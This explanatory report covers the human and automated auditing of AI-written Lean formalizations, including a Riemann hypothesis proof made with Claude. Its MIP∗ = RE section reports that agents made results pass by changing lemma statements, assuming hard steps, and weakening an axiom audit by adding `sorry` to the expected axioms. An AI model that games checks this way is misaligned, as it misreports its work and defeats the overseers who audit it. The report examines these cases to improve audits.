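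In Prove2Me, Chen and colleagues fix the audit surface, the statements that people must check, before the agents start. Each project is a mission with a main theorem, the definitions it needs and a set of milestone lemmas. The person who proposes the mission must confirm each statement individually, and a moderator reviews the mission before it opens. Nobody can edit the statements after publication. Agents can then add any number of intermediate lemmas without human review. A badly chosen lemma may waste effort, but it cannot change the statement of the main theorem.

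The person confirming the statements does not have to know Lean, because they can compare the source with an AI agent's back-translation. This lets many more people take part, but clicking a button does not prove that they compared the two carefully. The platform also stores finished lemmas for use in other missions. Anyone who wants to cite one as a result in its own right has to review its statement first.

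### The MIP∗ = RE formalization

The formalization behind MIP∗ = RE shows how agents can satisfy many separate checks without proving the intended result. Its central theorem is about a test in which a referee questions two provers who cannot communicate but may share entangled quantum particles. The provers claim to know a polynomial in several variables. The referee might pick a random line and a point on it, then ask one prover for the polynomial along the line and the other for its value at the point. According to the theorem, if the provers nearly always give consistent answers, their behaviour is close to choosing one polynomial without looking at the questions and answering from it.

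*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* reports that AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the library and that formalizing the theorem took 63 days. People set the goals, decided what to do when the Lean code and the published proof differed, and audited the result.

On April 29, `sorry` remained in only one place, the main theorem. But 114 of the project's 283 target results were still incomplete. Agents had made files compile by changing statements or assuming difficult steps:

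- The published proof shows that a certain sum over the edges of a graph equals a matrix. One agent defined the sum to be that matrix, which made the equation true by definition.
- Another lemma says that a measurement of a certain kind is close to a family of projections. The agent's version required only that suitable projections exist on an unrelated one-dimensional space, so it left out the closeness.
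- A third lemma constructs a measurement with certain properties. The agent's version took those properties as assumptions.

The kernel accepted all three. When the project restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten, a more accurate count of the remaining work. Agents filled the last placeholder on May 23.

The project added checks as it found new shortcuts. The table summarizes its records:

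| Check | What it found | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Invalid proofs | Changed statements and assumed steps |
| Axiom audit | An unfinished lemma behind an important theorem | Assumptions written as hypotheses |
| Scan for hypotheses that resemble the conclusion | One case, which a review had already found | The same assumption in different words |
| Scan for names such as `Bridge` or `Package` | Up to 63 suspicious declarations at a time | An assumption with an ordinary name |
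| AI review | The matrix definition and the one-dimensional space | The matrix definition, for 29 days |

The axiom audit began after an agent left out the proof of a classical soundness theorem in April. An automated tracker detected that another result depended on `sorryAx`. The project withdrew the change, turned the unproved theorem into an explicit hypothesis and made the audit compulsory. The finished quantum theorem does not depend on the classical results.

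On May 20, an agent repairing a failed axiom audit added `sorry` to the expected axioms. Another audit caught the edit after fourteen minutes, and the weakened check never reached the main version of the library. The instructions for AI reviewers were better protected because the system loaded them from a copy that the agent under review could not edit.

AI review was better at finding problems than at stopping them. A reviewer warned about the one-dimensional space, but the warning did not block the change. Someone opened an issue 19 minutes after the project accepted it.

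The two scans became compulsory on May 11. That day the number of suspicious names fell to zero, although agents proved one of the underlying lemmas only later. In the next two months, 49 of 4,113 automated runs failed. Timeouts and similar faults caused 42 failures, and the checks themselves caused seven. The low number may mean earlier reviews had found most problems, but a scan for names would also find nothing if agents had learned to choose other names.

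One of the original paper's authors compared the main theorem with the published version and, with the project team, read all the definitions the theorem depends on, down to Lean's basic notions. In July, the project exported the theorem and these definitions to a single file that imports only Mathlib, and used it as a challenge file for comparator. Extracting a challenge from a finished solution is risky, as Henrik Böving warned, but in this case people had read the definitions.

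The human audit also had to decide when the Lean theorem should differ from the paper. One step of the published proof uses the inequality

(1 + 1/(100m)) · (m² + 3) ≤ (m + 1)²

and justifies it by saying that m is at least 2. But the induction starts at m = 1, where the left side is 4.04 and the right side is 4. The project avoided the problem with a sharper estimate.

The theorem's statement also needed corrections. The error it permits is a multiple of k², where k is a parameter. For polynomials of degree 0, the printed conditions allowed k = 0, which would require perfect agreement. That is impossible if the provers answer 0 at one point and 1 at another, because a polynomial of degree 0 has the same value everywhere. The Lean theorem therefore requires k > 0, and it also strengthens another condition on k. A reviewer who insisted on an exact match with the paper would have rejected the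 correct theorem. Thomas Vidick has since used the library to complete a formal proof of MIP∗ = RE itself.

### The Stacks Project

In November 2026, Axiom Math announced a Lean version of the Stacks Project, an open reference work centred on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong started in 2005. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, AI agents turned the Stacks Project's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of code, or some 2,100 per page. The agents worked in parallel within a loose hierarchy and found many of their own tasks.

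Axiom wants people and AI systems to build on this library, so its definitions need the same scrutiny as Mathlib's. Mehta reports that one of the company's own Lean experts guided the agents at first, and that chief executive Carina Hong thinks the agents later developed taste on their own. The article does not mention anyone comparing the definitions with the original text. No outside audit appears to have been published by early December, so there is no measured error rate for the library.

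The Stacks Project provides a useful test of the definitions because it contains thousands of theorems that people stated independently of the Lean code, and a badly wrong definition would probably make some of them false. But the test works only if the agents kept the statements intact, and the human check of Meta's textbook library showed that a large number of accepted theorems is not enough evidence of that. There is also little older work to compare with. Axiom's Ashvin Swaminathan describes algebraic geometry as a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics.

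Reviewers could begin by checking a random sample of the definitions. If a share p of the definitions is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no wrong ones is about (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. So if experts checked 300 random definitions and found no mistakes, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% were wrong.

For a library with 10,000 definitions, though, 1% would be 100 mistakes. A mistake in a basic definition could also affect thousands of later theorems, while a mistake in a rarely used one might affect none. A better audit would combine the random sample with a complete review of the definitions that the most theorems depend on. A program can list these definitions using the same data it uses to compute an audit surface.

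### How far to trust AI reviewers

AI reviewers can find mistakes that careful people miss, as they did in the *Annals of Mathematics* dataset. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) describes a project in which several proprietary and open-weight AI models reviewed every chapter and main result. The authors corrected or narrowed a statement when a review found that it claimed too much. They also kept a log of false, vacuous and circular approaches, with counterexamples, so later agents could avoid them.

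These successes do not show how many mistakes the reviewers missed. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), specialized agents check the meaning of formal statements, but the developers still corrected the output by hand before releasing 110,910 lines of Lean. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) reports discouraging results from tests of systems that write ordinary peer reviews. Reviewing Lean code is easier in one respect, because the kernel has already checked the reasoning, but the reviewer still has to judge what the statements mean.

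An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the author, especially if both use the same model. For example, a model that wrongly treats `n.divisors` as excluding n could write the faulty definition `IsPerfect`, and a second copy of the model could approve it for the same reason. The MIP∗ = RE team similarly saw that reviewers could be as biased as the authors toward code that merely compiled.

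Using models from different companies should help, although they may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. Asking the reviewer for a formal test is safer than asking only for its opinion. For example, suppose a definition calls `n` perfect when the sum of `n.divisors` equals `n`. A reviewer that has to prove 6 is perfect under this definition will fail, whatever it believes about `n.divisors`, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 is 12.

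Human review is changing as agents become more capable. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an application built around human supervision because agents now write Lean faster than people can read it. The first version used a fixed sequence of agents that waited for human review. By late 2026, a coordinating agent could assign work to others and continue for hours without the user. When people review work less often, agents may build a great deal on a wrong definition before anyone finds it.

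## The audit of the Riemann hypothesis proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files rather than a conventional paper, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. In the note, he writes that serious work began on October 6 and that the breakthrough, which combined several mathematical methods, came on November 15.

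The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in English. They checked whether the statement was right, whether the code compiled, whether it proved exactly that statement, and whether it exploited a flaw in Lean. Kevin Buzzard had published these four questions on his blog on November 12, eight days before the release, and Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks and kept a public record of the results.

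### The statement

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part above 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to every complex number except 1. The function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every other zero has real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes below a large x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x · log x.

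Alpöge did not have to write this in Lean, because Mathlib already contained it:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The definition covers every complex number s that meets three conditions:

- The zeta function is 0 at s.
- No natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1). Since n starts at 0, this leaves out −2, −4, −6 and so on.
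- s is not 1. On paper the zeta function has no value there, but functions in Lean are total, so Mathlib has to give it one. If that value were 0, the hypothesis would be false without this condition. Mathlib's value is about −0.98, so the condition makes no difference.

The conclusion is that the real part of s is 1/2. The type of this fraction is worth checking, because in the natural numbers Lean rounds division down, making 1/2 equal to 0. Here `s.re` is a real number, so Lean treats 1/2 as a real number too.

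The audit surface also includes `riemannZeta`, which has a long and technical definition. A reader can avoid most of it by relying on two theorems in Mathlib. One shows that the function equals the sum above at every complex number with real part greater than 1. (Lean's sum starts at n = 0, but that term is 1/0, which Lean defines as 0.) The other shows that the function has a complex derivative everywhere except at 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so Mathlib's function must be the usual zeta function there.

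*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory of these functions to Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll also used the theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have blocked that proof. Others had also used the statement before Alpöge's release. A problem list from an American Institute of Mathematics workshop contains the theorem `riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis` with `sorry` as its proof, which is what a challenge file for this problem would look like.

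Alpöge's library also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the zeta function whose terms have repeating coefficients. Its statement needs a separate check, because copying the form of the definition above would make it false. For example, the sum over odd numbers, 1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + …, equals (1 − 2^(−s)) · ζ(s), which is 0 at s = 2πi/log 2. That zero has real part 0 and is not a negative even number. A correct version considers only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1.

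The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's record covers five main theorems, including generalized versions of the hypothesis for all Dirichlet characters, the functions that supply the coefficients of Dirichlet L-functions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that these results do not automatically extend to wider classes of L-functions.

### The builds

Dozens of people reported compiling the library without errors. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, an older guide for people who claim to have a proof, explains why outsiders can do this. A Lean project contains files that specify the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, so everyone compiles the same code against the same libraries.

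These people all obtained the same export file, which is more useful than the compilation itself. Sutherland also rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that his file matched byte for byte over more than 61.5 billion bytes, about ten times the size of the Mathlib export in the Lean Kernel Arena. The match shows that the build did not depend on anything it downloaded while running. One person's check also counts for everyone who has the same file.

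Alpöge wrote of the code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The quality of the code does not affect whether the theorem is true, because the theorem's statement does not refer to any of his definitions.

### The match with Mathlib's statement

A library of this size could contain a second definition called `RiemannHypothesis`, or an instance that changes what a symbol means. The auditors therefore wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. They compared it with Alpöge's theorem using comparator and the comparison mode of con-leche, a separately developed proof checker. Both comparisons showed that the theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. *Гипотеза Римана* reports that two comparison tools also confirmed the other four main theorems.

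The match rules out any extra hypothesis. The axiom audit found that all five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), which cites Sutherland's record. The proof therefore contains no `sorry`, uses no native evaluation and assumes no published theorem without proving it. The library had to prove any results it needed from the literature that were missing from Mathlib, which probably accounts for some of its length.

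### Possible flaws in Lean

Few mathematicians doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so the conclusion gave no warning of a kernel bug, as the Collatz "disproof" had done in July. The auditors had to rely on the checkers. These are the main results as of November 22:

| Checker | What it checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Each file's compiled module | Accepted all 175,187 | Not reported |
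| Official kernel | The whole export | Sutherland's run unfinished | – |
| nanoda | The whole export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche | The whole export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | The whole export | Accepted | Not reported |
| lean4lean | Each file's compiled module | Accepted all 175,187 | Not reported |

Nanoda used 80 threads. The lean4lean checker reached its limit on computation steps in five modules and stopped without finding a mistake. All five passed when Sutherland raised the limit and reran them.

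The reports differ slightly on whether the official kernel had finished checking the full export. The joint statement of November 21 includes it among the programs that had checked the export, but a day later Sutherland still listed his own run as in progress, along with an end-to-end check. Someone else may have completed a run before him. The discrepancy matters little, because the official kernel had already accepted every module separately and other kernels had accepted the whole file.

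The Collatz proof got past two kernels, so agreement between kernels does not guarantee that a proof is correct. According to the joint statement, formal proofs that take set theory for granted show that neither con-leche nor con-ron can ever accept a wrong proof. These proofs also address the worry that Lean's logic itself might be inconsistent. ENTER.CO credits nanoda with such a proof too, but the joint statement does not.

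To go undetected, an exploit would now have to work in both the official kernel and nanoda, and get past two programs with correctness proofs. According to Xataka, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being amiss is "approximately zero". That judgment is fair for a proof that passed all these checks, but it depends on set theory being consistent and on the verified kernels running as their proofs describe.

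### Equivalents of the hypothesis

Sutherland also tested whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Jeffrey Lagarias published an especially simple one in 2002, which illustrates the idea whether or not Sutherland used it. For every positive whole number n,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · log Hₙ.

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, including n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 6, the left side is 12 and the right side is about 12.8. Lagarias proved that the inequality holds for every n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true.

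If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong in a way that every reviewer had missed, Alpöge's theorem would be about the zeros of some other function. But if someone derives Lagarias's inequality from the theorem in Lean, a skeptical reader no longer has to trust that definition. The inequality involves only divisors, exponentials and logarithms, and Lagarias's published argument shows that it implies the usual Riemann hypothesis.

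This avoids a weakness of equivalence tests inside Lean, where any two proved theorems imply each other. The link between the inequality and the hypothesis comes from a paper that appeared before anyone knew whether either was true. However, the test would not catch a kernel bug, since a hidden proof of `False` would also prove the inequality.

### Why this case was favourable

People other than Alpöge had written and reviewed the one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis before he had a proof. The statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, so a search for its audit surface would not reach any of the 17 million lines in his library, and nobody had to decide whether Claude had defined anything correctly.

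Few AI-written developments are like this. OpenAI's repository for the Connes conjecture had to supply definitions, which became the main subject of dispute. The Lean version of the Stacks Project has thousands of definitions that other people are meant to use, so its audit surface will always be more than one line.

The fame of the Riemann hypothesis also helped the audit. Dozens of volunteers compiled the code within about a day, and some supplied computing resources or checkers they had written themselves. The same programs could check an equally long proof of an obscure theorem, but fewer people would probably volunteer to run them or question the theorem's statement.

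### Explanation and the Clay prize

The audit established that the theorem is true but did not explain why. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. Alpöge himself acknowledges that the argument uses methods outside his field that he does not fully understand. According to Mint, he wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

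Nobody knows how long a readable version would be. Alpöge later said the length given in many news reports, 250,000 pages, was a joke, and he thinks much of the material may be unnecessary. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians working together could shorten the proof to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. He says understanding a proof, rather than just knowing it exists, may lead to new conjectures and new areas of mathematics.

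Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft explaining the methods to other mathematicians. Any such explanation will need ordinary review, because it may differ from the proof that Lean checked, as OpenAI's Navier-Stokes manuscript did.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. The institute has since moved it from "Unsolved problems" to "Active problems". HeadTopics' headline, *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, describes this as recognition that the problem is solved, but the article lists several remaining steps. A solution normally has to appear in a recognized, peer-reviewed mathematics journal, though the institute's board can accept a less formal publication if its scientific advisers recommend it. At least two years must pass after that publication, and the solution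 must win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute also has to decide whether to appoint a committee of experts to examine the solution in detail.
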